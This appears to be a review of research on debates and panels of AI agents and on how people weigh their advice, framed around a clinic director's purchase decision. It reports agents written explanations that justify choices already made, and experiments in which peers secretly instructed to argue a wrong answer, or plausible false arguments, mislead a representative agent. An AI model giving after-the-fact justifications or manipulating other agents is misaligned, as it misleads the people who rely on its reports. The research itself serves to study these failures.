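Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed their answers after a debate. Members who were outnumbered before the discussion changed their answers in 25 per cent of cases, and members of the majority in 8 per cent. When the researchers required the panels to agree, these rates were 54 and 5 per cent. The requirement also lowered accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Nearly all of this drop came from panels where most members had started with the right answer, whose accuracy fell from 92.6 to 81.9 per cent. A single mistaken member, or a failure to agree (which counted as a wrong answer), could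 make a panel's answer wrong when a vote would have been right.

In three-member panels of copies, outnumbered judges with the right belief gave up a right answer 26 per cent of the time, while those with the wrong belief adopted one 18 per cent of the time. In mixed panels the pattern reversed, with rates of 19 and 26 per cent. The reversal is statistically reliable only in panels of seven. Because the mixed panels differed from the others in both models and personas, the experiment can't show which caused the reversal.

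After a debate, votes by three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 53.8 per cent of the time, much more often than panels that had to agree. A clinic that wants AI judges would therefore do better to collect separate verdicts and count them.

### Would one ordinary adviser do as well?

Neither experiment with people included the adviser that the clinic director would probably use otherwise, a single AI model that gives its best answer. But Rahman and colleagues report how judges did with consultants who happened to be right and with those who happened to be wrong, which is enough to estimate roughly how judges would do with such an adviser.

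| Consultant argued for | Judge's first answer | Sessions | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| The right answer | Wrong | 83 | 74.7% |
| The wrong answer | Right | 140 | 49.3% |
| The wrong answer | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

Pooling the first two rows, judges were right in 183 of 218 sessions with a correct consultant, or 83.9 per cent. Pooling the last two, they were right in 86 of 230 with a wrong one, or 37.4 per cent. If an adviser is right a share $q$ of the time, and people respond to it as they did to the consultants, their accuracy will be

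$$A(q) = 0.839\,q + 0.374\,(1-q)$$

When $q$ is about 0.70, this equals the 70.1 per cent accuracy that judges reached after a debate. People's accuracy would be 74.6 per cent with an adviser who was right 80 per cent of the time, and 79.3 per cent with one who was right 90 per cent of the time. On this estimate, the director should prefer a debate only if her adviser would be wrong on more than about three questions in ten.

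The calculation assumes that people would treat an ordinary adviser as these judges treated a consultant. They might trust it more, which would make good advisers more helpful and bad ones more harmful. The break-even point would still be about 70 per cent, because someone who always followed an adviser with 70 per cent accuracy would also be right 70 per cent of the time.

A more serious worry is that honest mistakes may be harder to spot than falsehoods a consultant was assigned to defend. A consultant assigned a falsehood may struggle to argue for it, whereas one who is sincerely wrong has probably seen evidence that would mislead most people. In the COVID-19 sessions, consultants who disagreed with the judge persuaded the judge 75 per cent of the time when they were right and 51 per cent when they were wrong, so the judges had some ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

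People can't always tell true arguments from false ones. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students discuss science and logic questions with GPT-4.5, which argued for assigned answers. In the first experiment, 123 students each had five conversations, and in the last one the model always disagreed with the student on a question the student was unsure about. It persuaded students 82 per cent of the time when its answer was false and 76 per cent when it was true, a difference that could be due to chance. Suppose people start with 62 per cent accuracy, always keep an answer that an adviser agrees with, and follow the adviser 60 per cent of the time when it disagrees, whether or not it is right. The adviser would then have to be right about three-quarters of the time for them to end up as accurate as people who read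 a debate.

In the same research, students who learned the right answer after each conversation responded to a model's record. A model that had been right four times out of four persuaded them in the last conversation 95 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for one that had been wrong every time. In experiments without this feedback, a model's record made no such difference, and Jones and colleagues report that people still followed a consistently wrong model 48 per cent of the time. A director who never finds out which past recommendations were right may therefore respond to a reliable adviser much as she would to a consultant, as assumed in the calculation, but she would also keep following a bad adviser.

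*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to the missing comparison. In its experiment, 192 people answered four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an OpenAI model that they knew was usually but not always right. The model had answered three of the four questions correctly when asked directly. Half of the people first read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

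People who read both arguments were right 73 per cent of the time and the others 69 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The formula above predicts 72 per cent for an adviser of this quality, which is close to these results. Those who read the arguments followed the model less and did better on the questions it got wrong, which again looks like protection against a misleading adviser. However, their Brier scores were worse, at 0.376 against 0.329, because doubting the model was usually a mistake. Both groups were less accurate than the model, which was right 75 per cent of the time. The arguments never answered each other as they would in a full debate, and rebuttals might have helped.

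In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers saw a model's answer to each question and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They were right on about 74 per cent of the questions, no better than the model, which was right on 75 per cent. They also grew more confident in the model's answers, even when those answers were wrong.

Today's models would often score well above the 70 per cent threshold. On the questions about little-known science, a person who copied the answers GPT-4o gave before any debate would have been right 86 per cent of the time, while people who read debates between two copies of a stronger model were right 59 per cent of the time. Those questions suited the models, whose training data probably included the facts, but the director's question about her own clinic may not suit them. Copying also works only if the adviser is trying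 to give the right answer. If the only agent available came from the vendor of the screening tool, the director would be much closer to the position of the judges who faced a consultant, and a second agent to argue against it would be useful.

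## Whether agents change their answers for good reasons

How much the director should trust a joint answer from three agents depends on how they came to agree. Suppose each agent is right 70 per cent of the time and they err independently. Before any discussion, all three agree in 37 of 100 cases, and 93 per cent of those unanimous answers are right. In the other 63 cases they split two to one, and the majority is right 70 per cent of the time. If the agents then talk and the odd one out always gives in, the joint answer is still right 78 per cent of the time, the same as a majority vote before discussion. But every case now looks unanimous, so the director can't tell the answers that are 93 per cent likely to be right from those that are 70 per cent likely.

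If an agent that disagrees with the others changes its answer only when it hears a good argument, discussion improves the joint answer, and agreement is better evidence that the answer is right. Similarly, an objection is a useful warning if the agent would choose a different answer, but some agents object only because their instructions tell them to.

### Right answers lost in discussion

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) formed ten different groups of three agents from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (listed from strongest to weakest). Each group answered 100 questions from each of three standard tests, and the researchers repeated this five times. The agents then read one another's reasoning and revised their answers over two rounds. The table compares the accuracy of the majority answer before and after discussion for six of the groups.

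| Group | Common sense | General knowledge | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6% → 74.8% | 81.4% → 82.2% | 94.0% → 94.4% |
| Three Llama | 63.0% → 58.6% | 61.6% → 57.8% | 87.6% → 84.2% |
| Three Mistral | 44.4% → 39.4% | 33.6% → 24.4% | 43.6% → 46.4% |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6% → 72.4% | 82.8% → 80.8% | 93.4% → 93.0% |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2% → 50.2% | 51.8% → 43.6% | 82.6% → 75.8% |
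| One of each | 66.6% → 65.4% | 57.8% → 63.4% | 86.8% → 90.2% |

Discussion lowered accuracy in all ten groups on common-sense questions, in seven on general knowledge and in four on maths. Many of the changes are small enough to be due to chance, but the difference between subjects makes sense. In a maths problem, an agent can point to the step that went wrong. But one common-sense question asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing, and no argument can prove that the option "wearing out" is better or worse than "falling apart".

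Agents moved from right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it. Wynn and colleagues told the agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, but this didn't reduce the losses in accuracy and in many cases increased them.

These results look like conformity, but the experiment can't establish that, because an agent might also have changed its answer if the researchers had simply asked it again.

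### Changes that happen without any discussion

In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents change their answers with and without seeing other agents' answers. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions, and the researchers kept 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions, starting from the same first answer each time. Agents changed their answers 37 per cent of the time when they reconsidered alone, 47 per cent when they saw the others' answers, and 51 per cent when they also saw the others' reasons. In more than half of the cases where an agent changed its answer after seeing the others' answers, it also did so when it reconsidered alone, though not always to the same new answer.

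Among agents that kept their answer when alone, 29 per cent switched to another agent's answer after seeing the other agents' answers without reasons. These switches are the clearest evidence of conformity, but not all of them were harmful. Of the 960 switches, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 introduced one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Other agents' answers are evidence, so giving them some weight can be sensible. Hao and colleagues adjusted for how many others had backed the agent's first answer, and found that wrong agents adopted a right answer 33 per cent of the time when another agent offered one, while right agents adopted a wrong answer 24 per cent of the time.

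Another 487 agents kept their answer when alone and when shown only the other agents' answers, but switched to another agent's answer after reading the reasons. Of these, 146 corrected a mistake and 166 gave up a right answer. This group may have been unusually hard to correct, since agents that were easier to persuade had already switched. Still, agents that reliably recognised sound reasoning would have done better.

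Exchanging reasons did not make the group more accurate. The majority answer was right on 77.35 per cent of the 4,900 questions both when the agents reconsidered alone and when they read one another's reasons. Reading the reasons corrected 107 majority answers and made 107 others wrong, and the exchange used 57 per cent more tokens.

### More unanimous mistakes

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, applied the same kind of control to longer debates. They ran groups of three identical agents on three small models, using 2,400 questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. In the comparison condition, called reflection, each agent answered for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' messages, so any difference between debate and reflection comes from the messages.

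On questions with a known answer, all three agents agreed on a wrong answer more often after debate. The rate rose from 6.6 to 9.8 per cent with Qwen3.5-9B and from 11.8 to 19.2 per cent with Llama-3.1-8B. Across the three models, the increase compared with reflection was 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points. Debate therefore made agreement a less reliable sign that an answer was right. However, the majority answer after debate was slightly more accurate than a vote on the first answers, by 1.2 points with both Qwen and Gemma-4-E4B and by 0.5 points with Llama, though the Llama gain is uncertain.

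When a group of three agents began with a two-to-one split and ended unanimous, it settled on the initial majority's answer 73 to 83 per cent of the time. When the initial majority was wrong, debate with Qwen or Llama ended with all agents on that wrong answer 76 per cent of the time, compared with 54 and 43 per cent under reflection. Carro and colleagues' panels of identical AI judges similarly drifted towards the majority.

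Batra and colleagues also used the formula for correlated errors to calculate how many independent agents each group was equivalent to. On questions where the agents initially disagreed, three agents were equivalent to 1.70 to 2.10 independent ones after twelve rounds of reflection. After twelve rounds of debate, they were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07, so the second and third agents' agreement added almost no evidence.

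### Explanations that follow the choice

A transcript usually includes an agent's explanation for changing its answer. Batra and colleagues tested whether the explanation came before the choice by making agents choose just after reading the others' messages, before they could write anything. Among Qwen agents that went on to change their answer in debate, 65 per cent already chose the new answer at this point, compared with 22 per cent of those that changed during reflection. The gap was smaller with Llama (52 against 35 per cent) and large again with Gemma (49 against 13 per cent).

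For many agents, then, the written explanation probably justifies a choice they had already made. That choice may still have been thoughtful, since an agent can take in an argument while reading it. The researchers tested this by showing Qwen only parts of another agent's message. Seeing just the answer multiplied the odds that Qwen would choose the other agent's answer over its own by about 1.8, while seeing the reasons without the line stating the answer multiplied them by about 3.7. Readers can often tell which answer a set of reasons supports, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from that of the answer. Like the test by Zhao and colleagues, though, it suggests that agents do more than count answers.

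Agents that respond to reasons may also respond to bad ones. Hao and colleagues had another agent present a wrong answer in four ways, using 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to be misled. The table shows how often each model accepted the wrong answer.

| What the other agent wrote | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and a claim that it was correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
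| Generic text that did not solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but false argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

GPT-4o accepted the wrong answer more often when the message merely resembled reasoning, whereas DeepSeek accepted it less often. A plausible false argument worked best on all three models. The researchers picked cases where GPT-4o was vulnerable, so these rates are not typical of ordinary debates, but they show that models differ greatly in what persuades them.

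### Numbers, expertise, length and rhetoric

In many councils, one agent reads the others' opinions and writes the final answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested an agent in this position, which they call the representative. It read short opinions from five other agents, some of which had secret instructions to argue for the same wrong answer.

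The questions included science problems and short stories about people of different races. Some of the stories gave the answer, and for the rest the right response was that nobody could know. The table shows the representative's accuracy.

| Representative and questions | No wrong peers | Two | Three | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, science | 53.8% | 47.8% | 41.2% | 19.5% |
| GPT-4o, text gives the answer | 99.2% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 51.6% |
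| GPT-4o, text doesn't give it | 99.0% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini, text gives the answer | 99.5% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 71.7% |
| o4-mini, text doesn't give it | 99.0% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 27.8% |

Accuracy fell only a little when two of the five peers were wrong, but sharply once three were. The other model, o4-mini, reasons before it answers. When all five peers were wrong, it did much better than GPT-4o if the text contained the answer, but only slightly better if it didn't.

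More capable peers were also more misleading. A small Qwen model got 29.9 per cent of academic questions right when three copies of itself misled it, and 22.6 per cent when the misleading peers came from a model twice its size. When a single wrong peer wrote three paragraphs instead of a sentence, a larger Qwen model scored about ten points lower on questions about stories that gave the answer. Appeals to expertise or logic also made this larger model less accurate on academic questions, but didn't mislead the smaller one any further.

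The experiment may overstate how easily agents yield. Ko and colleagues told the representative to integrate the others' views and choose "based on the responses generated by other agents". They also told it not to explain its choice, and it hadn't answered the question itself beforehand. If five reports agree, an agent that follows them is largely doing what it was told. The result still matters for anyone whose council works this way, because a person who reads only the final answer relies on an agent that may not have checked anything.

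An agent can reasonably give some weight to the source of an answer. Batra and colleagues described another agent to three models as either a professor or an ordinary member of the public, with a good or bad record on similar questions. The record influenced all three models more than the title did. A professor with a poor record had less influence than an agent with no description.

### Arguments that hardly move anyone

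Qian found almost the opposite problem. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 opinion questions from international surveys, such as whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl. Before each turn, an agent received a friendly instruction to seek common ground, a hostile instruction to test the other's position, or no instruction about tone.

Qian measured the same debates in five ways, or layers, because an agent can express disagreement without changing its view of the question.

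| Layer | Measurement | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| A | How far an agent reported agreeing with the message it was answering | Strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions and 10–19% under hostile ones |
| B | How much agreement another model found in the reply's text | It matched the agent's own label in 82–92% of replies |
| C | Whether an agent's answer changed from one of its turns to the next | The chosen option changed 4–5% of the time |
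| D | How likely a model was to choose its earlier option again, and how strongly it endorsed its earlier statement | The option stayed nearly certain, while one model's endorsement weakened after criticism |
| E | Whether an agent's last answer differed from its first | The option was the same in 92–97% of comparisons |

In one hostile exchange, the models GPT-5.6 Terra and Inkling both completely rejected the idea that university matters more for boys than for girls. Terra still attacked two of Inkling's reasons, that university suits everyone and that it is a fundamental right. Inkling conceded both points and rewrote its explanation, but kept its answer. Someone skimming the transcript could think the models disagreed about the question itself.

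Stronger opposition made little difference to how often agents changed their answers. In an additional test, Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the other's central conclusion. The share of replies in which the other agent reported disagreeing rose from 26 to 76 per cent, but it changed its option only 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 6.4 per cent in the ordinary debates. People may dismiss an appointed devil's advocate's objections as an act, but this agent wasn't doing that, because it didn't know about the instruction.

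When an agent explicitly conceded, saying that it strongly agreed with an objection to its own view, it changed its option in 55 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the mix of models. When it kept disagreeing, it changed its option in at most about 3 per cent of cases. Each mix had only 16 to 20 such concessions, so the rates for concessions are rough.

An agent that keeps its answer isn't necessarily being stubborn, especially when the question has no right answer. Agents that start with the same option, as Terra and Inkling did, also have little reason to change it.

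### Logic puzzles

Debate looks much better in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), which used puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and a spy may do either. In one puzzle, Violet says that Rachel is telling the truth, and Olivia says that exactly one of Violet and Rachel is telling the truth. Violet and Rachel must both be truthful or both be lying, so Olivia's statement is false and she can't be a knight. An agent that called her a knight would have no good answer to this argument.

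Teams of three agents first solved each puzzle alone. They then discussed one character at a time and could revise their view of that character. The share of puzzles that the team solved completely rose from 17 to 69 per cent with four characters and from 3 to 36 per cent with eight. A stronger model could break ties in the team's final answer, but that doesn't explain the whole gain, because the agents' own final answers also improved, from 35 to 77 per cent on the four-character puzzles.

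Part of the gain may come from working through the puzzle step by step. Wu and colleagues didn't include agents that did this alone, so the experiment can't show how much the other agents' arguments added.

Even on logic puzzles, agents that began a discussion in a wrong majority usually failed to correct themselves. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini did so 34 and 30 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 3.6 per cent of the time in one team. Wu and colleagues also asked another model to rate the arguments. Agents that followed highly rated arguments ended up right more than 90 per cent of the time, while most of those that didn't were right less than 55 per cent of the time. Some of this difference is to be expected, because a sound argument in a logic puzzle leads to the right answer. But it also suggests that weaker agents fail partly because they can't recognise sound arguments.

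### Why some agents yield and others don't

The studies conflict less than they appear to. Hao and colleagues counted changes only on questions where agents had disagreed, while Qian also included agents that already shared an answer. Hao's method will find far more changes, even if the agents in both studies are equally firm.

Agents also seem to stick to an answer once they have given it. In Qian's experiment, the probability that the model Qwen3.8-27B would choose a particular option rose from 46 to 93 per cent after it had stated that option as its own. When Batra and colleagues labelled another agent's response as the model's own earlier answer, without changing the wording, the odds that the model would choose that answer rose by a factor of about two to four. The representative tested by Ko and colleagues had no earlier answer to stick to.

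Models also differ greatly in how often they change their answers. On the same set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12 per cent of its answers when it reconsidered alone, while Qwen3-Plus changed 74 per cent. Qian's GPT-5.6 models discussed opinion questions, while the much older GPT-4o models that yielded so readily to false arguments answered questions with known answers. Comparing them therefore doesn't show that newer models are firmer.

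The best explanation for when debate helps is whether agents can check an argument. Arguments can be checked in Wu's logic puzzles and in the maths problems on which Wynn's groups lost the least accuracy. Using Qwen models, Batra and colleagues found that debate beat voting by 15 points on academic reasoning problems but had no advantage elsewhere. The agents must also be capable of doing the checking, since three Llama agents did worse at school maths after discussing it.

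### Reading agreement and dissent in a transcript

The agents' first answers can help the clinic director judge their final agreement. If all three recommended buying the screening tool before reading one another's messages, their agreement is stronger evidence than if they had begun divided, though copies of one model may still share a mistake. Batra and colleagues studied debates on questions with known answers where the agents initially disagreed. After twelve rounds, nearly all the groups were unanimous, and 40 to 57 per cent were unanimously wrong, depending on the model. The questions were hard, and with only about 45 groups per model, the exact rates are uncertain. The results still give the director reason to be wary of unanimity that follows an initial split.

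The director should then look at why the third agent changed its answer. Suppose it opposed the purchase because the tool can't grade a fifth of the photographs, then withdrew its objection after another agent quoted the clinic's rule that patients with ungradable photographs see a specialist. The director can check that rule. If the third agent wrote only that its colleagues had made a thorough case, she would do better to treat the result as two votes against one.

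When agents appear to disagree, the person making the decision should compare the options the agents would choose and ignore their tone, because two agents may argue fiercely over reasons while both recommend buying. The person should also find out whether an agent was told to object. If it was, only the reasons it gives should affect the decision, since it was told to disagree.

Telling agents to think for themselves may not help. Hao and colleagues gave such an instruction to the 20% of agents most likely to copy others. It reduced harmful answer changes by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, and accuracy did not measurably improve.

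Qian suggests giving agents different information instead, but hasn't tested the idea. One agent could read the vendor's trial report while another examined the clinic's photographs and referral records. An agent might then change its answer because it had learned something new, and the director could trace the change to a document. But this could create a hidden profile like the partners', so she would have to let the agents talk before they voted.

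## Whether people weigh a panel's disagreement or follow its majority

If the clinic director asks for the agents' separate answers instead of a joint one, she can see whether they agree, but this helps her only if she gives their agreement the right weight. Psychologists distinguish two reasons for following a majority. In informational conformity, people treat the others' agreement as evidence, which is sensible when the advisers make different mistakes. In normative conformity, people go along because they don't want to stand apart, regardless of who is right.

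### Panels of one, three and five

Tsuchiya and Baba tested how people use such panels with 348 workers from a Japanese crowdsourcing site. Each person made 50 predictions of one kind. Some judged from a short profile whether an American in about 1994 earned more than $50,000 a year. Others predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet their partner again. They answered, read the advice and answered again. Their first answers were right 64 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for each adviser.

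In the main study, 260 people got one, three or five advisers. On the income task, those with three advisers were right 73.7 per cent of the time, compared with 70.6 per cent for those with one. On the dating task, the medians were about 68 per cent with three advisers and 64 per cent with one. The number of advisers made no reliable difference on the reoffending task, and five advisers didn't reliably beat one on any task. But each group had only about 30 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from five. It also doesn't show that five advisers are worse than three.

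The advisers were much simpler than today's agents. Each was a decision tree, a small program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no rules, and GPT-4o turned its main reasons into a short explanation. People read the explanations one at a time and had to identify the features each one stressed. Someone with five advisers did this for 250 explanations in a session of about 50 minutes. The advisers never answered one another, so the results apply to panels, and a debate might have a different effect.

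### What a single dissenter changed

The panel had three advisers, so it was either unanimous or split two to one. The table shows how often people switched when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task and panel | All such cases | When the majority was right | When the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, unanimous | 84% | 90% | 79% |
| Income, split | 44% | 46% | 40% |
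| Reoffending, unanimous | 56% | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending, split | 28% | 31% | 25% |
| Dating, unanimous | 63% | 59% | 68% |
| Dating, split | 35% | 37% | 35% |

On the income task, people kept a right answer against a wrong panel only 21 per cent of the time when it was unanimous, but 60 per cent of the time when it was split. That looks like a strong argument for showing dissent. But a dissenter also made people much less likely to accept a majority that was right. In most rows, people followed right and wrong majorities at similar rates, so they were responding mainly to the count. (The rates for wrong unanimous panels are rough, because each person met few such cases.)

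Following the majority still often helped, because unanimous panels were usually right. Accuracy rose after unanimous advice on the reoffending and dating tasks, but not on the income task, where people had already done well on the cases where the panel agreed. After split advice, accuracy rose on all three tasks.

The researchers didn't choose which cases would split the panel, so those cases may have been harder, but difficulty alone doesn't explain why people switched less. On the income task, people were less confident in their first answers when the panel turned out to be split, which would normally make them more willing to take advice.

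Most of this conformity was probably informational, meaning that people treated the advisers' answers as evidence of what was correct. People with panels reported little pressure from the advisers, with average ratings between 1.1 and 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 6. Another 88 people received advice from panels of three with human faces, names and a conversational tone, but on average these features didn't change how often people switched. If people had mainly wanted to fit in, human-like advisers should have had more influence.

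Tsuchiya and Baba think some normative conformity also occurred. Among people with five advisers on the reoffending task, those who felt more pressure tended to switch more often, with a correlation of 0.42. But this was one of 18 such correlations in the main study. Only three were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

### Why a three-to-two split brought no gain

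With five advisers, accuracy rose on every task after a four-to-one vote, but on none after a three-to-two vote. On the income task, people who disagreed with the majority switched 88 per cent of the time when all five advisers agreed, 74 per cent after a four-to-one vote and 30 per cent after a three-to-two vote. Their confidence also fell after the narrow votes, from 3.8 to 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Tsuchiya and Baba blame confusion, since people had to reconcile five conflicting explanations.

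There was also less to gain from a narrow vote. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the margin is itself evidence. If five independent advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, a three-to-two majority is also right only 70 per cent of the time, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one. A four-to-one majority is right 93 per cent of the time. Someone who is right 64 per cent of the time would gain six percentage points by always following the three-to-two majority, but only about two by switching to it in 30 per cent of disagreements regardless of who was right. An experiment with about 30 people per group would probably miss a two-point gain. Lower confidence after a narrow vote may also be well calibrated.

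This can't be the whole explanation, because a two-to-one majority carries the same weight, yet people improved after those votes. On all three tasks, they switched more often after a two-to-one vote, so confusion may have held them back when there were five advisers. The cases that divided five advisers almost evenly may also have been especially hard. The experiment can't separate these possibilities.

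Larger panels look divided more often, even as their majorities become more reliable. Sasahara and colleagues call a panel visibly split when at least two advisers are on each side. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 per cent of the time, the majority is almost always right, yet the panel is visibly split 61 per cent of the time. If each adviser is right 70 per cent of the time, a visible split becomes more likely than a correct majority once the panel has 14 members. Someone who treated every visible split as a sign of failure would therefore trust a panel less often as it grew and its majority became more reliable.

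If a panel disagrees much less often than independent advisers would, and easy questions or unequal skill don't explain it, its members probably share mistakes. Agents that have already talked to one another may seem more united than they are. Ni and Zou (2026) found in *Silent Dissent* that agents that gave in to a majority could still represent their original premise internally.

### Whether a second opinion improves judgement

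Tsuchiya and Baba compared cases on which the advisers happened to agree or disagree. A better-controlled test is to show a second opinion to some people and withhold it from others. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) did this in three experiments, reported in *Does More Advice Help?* Everyone judged whether the same 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right on 15 of them.

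In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw the verdict of another crowd worker. The researchers chose workers who agreed with the AI on about 77, 51 or 30 per cent of the reviews. Every kind of second opinion reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and none reliably changed accuracy. Overreliance fell most when the second opinion came from the workers who agreed with the AI on about 30 per cent of the reviews, even though those workers must have been wrong on at least nine of the 20. They disagreed with the AI on about 14 reviews, and it was wrong on only five.

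In rough estimates from the researchers' statistical model, a typical person without a second opinion followed the AI about 87 per cent of the time when it was right and 79 per cent when it was wrong. When the second opinion came from a worker who usually agreed with the AI but this time disagreed, these rates fell to about 67 and 55 per cent. People therefore had some ability to tell which objections were sound, but they also abandoned a lot of good advice.

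Whether showing a minority view helps depends on how often the objector is right. Suppose the director makes 400 decisions with an AI that is right on 300, and she reacts to objections as these people did. A second adviser who is right 70 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent of the AI's, will object to 90 of the AI's right answers and 70 of its wrong ones. She will lose about 18 right answers and avoid about 17 mistakes, so the objections won't help her overall. If the second adviser is right 90 per cent of the time, she will lose about 6 right answers and avoid about 22 mistakes. If it is right half the time, she will lose 30 and avoid 12. These figures leave out the smaller effect of hearing the second adviser agree.

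In the second experiment, with 516 people, Lu and colleagues told some people that the second opinion came from another worker and others that it came from another AI. The label made no reliable difference. People again relied less on both good and bad advice, and in two of the four groups with second opinions, they were less accurate than people without one.

The third experiment had 336 participants in three groups, two of which could request a second opinion by clicking a button. Having the button still reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. Lu and colleagues also compared people who used the button at least once with similar people who had no button. The button users did better in one case, when the second adviser usually agreed with the AI. They relied less on wrong advice without rejecting more right advice. But they had chosen to use the button, so they may have been more careful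 from the start. Comparing them with similar people reduces this problem but may not remove it.

### Pressure on questions of opinion

A majority is evidence only if the question has an answer that the advisers can know. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (Song, Tan and colleagues, 2025), an early study of groups of agents, had 94 people discuss whether public roads should allow self-driving cars and whether violent video games make young people violent. The second question is partly factual, but the researchers measured changes of opinion on both and didn't score anyone as right or wrong. Each person talked with one, three or five agents, which took the person's side on one topic and the opposite side on the other. The agents used the same scripted arguments regardless of group size, so people in larger groups didn't hear any additional arguments.

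On a six-point scale, people who disagreed with three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while those who disagreed with one moved 0.16 points away from its view. Five agents didn't reliably move people more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that people felt pushed by five agents and resisted, but the differences between the groups don't establish this.

When the agents took people's own side, opinions became 0.25 points more extreme with one agent, 0.13 with three and 0.58 with five. Neither group's increase differed reliably from the increase with one agent, so the study doesn't clearly show that a group of like-minded agents makes opinions more extreme than one does.

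People felt more pressure to agree with groups of agents, rating it about 3.8 on a seven-point scale with five agents and 3.0 with one. One person said the agents seemed like a school clique, "kinda like mean girls but with AI". People didn't report learning more from a group. Song and colleagues conclude that the agents had normative influence but no extra informational influence, perhaps because people thought of them as one system repeating itself.

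Two features of the experiment may have exaggerated the effect of the number of agents. A host agent pointed out when the other agents all agreed, which made at least two people feel like outsiders. The people who faced five agents were also about seven years younger on average than the others, and within that group younger people tended to report more pressure.

Agents may exert normative pressure on matters of opinion and informational pressure on matters of fact. The two experiments fit that idea, but they measured conformity differently. Song and colleagues asked people what had influenced them, which people may not know or may not admit. The evidence for informational conformity on the prediction tasks comes mainly from how people changed their answers.

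In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity* (2025), people who saw several responses from a language model to the same question seemed to welcome disagreement more when they wanted advice than when they wanted facts. Some used consistency between the responses to check an answer, which is risky because one model can repeat the same mistake. Seeing several responses didn't significantly change how trustworthy or reliable people found the model.

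The director's choice involves both kinds of question. How many cases the screening tool misses is a factual question, and a second well-informed agent that reports the same figure adds some evidence. Whether the clinic should spend its money on eye disease or on something else depends partly on what the partners value. If five agents favour spending on eye disease, that doesn't make it more important, but it might make a partner reluctant to argue for something else. A vendor could easily create such a majority by running one model under five names.

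### When agents join the group

In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents took part as ordinary members of groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, the members formed random pairs and each wrote a sentence describing the same abstract shape. They then saw their partner's sentence and earned more if the two were similar. Nobody told the people whether any members were agents. The researchers measured how similar the whole group's descriptions were in the last round.

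| Agents | People | Similarity of final descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the group converged on the kind of description people favoured, which likened the shape to a sitting rabbit. With 18 agents, it converged on the agents' language of triangles and squares. It converged less with eight or 12 agents. The agents started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. In groups with at least eight agents, people moved further towards the agents' language than the agents did towards theirs.

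When asked later about nine of their rounds, people were about half a point less willing, on a five-point scale, to adopt a description if they thought an AI partner had written it. They were more willing to adopt descriptions close to the group's norm, whoever had written them. In the group with 18 agents, people were more willing to adopt descriptions they attributed to AI, even though they agreed less with the final description than people in the group with three agents did.

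These results are suggestive at best. The study had 127 people, including those in three further groups that tested different kinds of agent, and only six of them faced 18 agents. There was just one group for each number of agents, so a group's result may partly reflect chance events in its early rounds. A different model could also change the results, as similarity rose from 0.53 to 0.73 with eight agents from a weaker model. Conforming was also sensible, since no description was right and the game paid people to match their partners. Chen and colleagues show how a group's shared language can shift towards that of its agents, but people might resist more if agreeing meant making a bad decision.

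### Watching agents argue and displaying dissent

People can also watch agents argue before deciding, as in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment. The experiment compared debate with a single consultant, so it can't show whether people would have judged just as well after reading a short list of the arguments on each side.

Designers have built richer displays. *Perspectra* (2025) presents a panel of expert agents as discussion threads and a mind map, and lets the user reply to any message or call in a particular expert. In *AgentPanel* (2026), 20 researchers posted scientific questions, left agents to discuss them and returned to read and question the results. In a questionnaire, they then rated the ideas, the diversity of the agents and the experience. Such ratings can help improve a product, but they don't measure the quality of people's decisions, and people may enjoy a discussion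 and still reach a worse decision.

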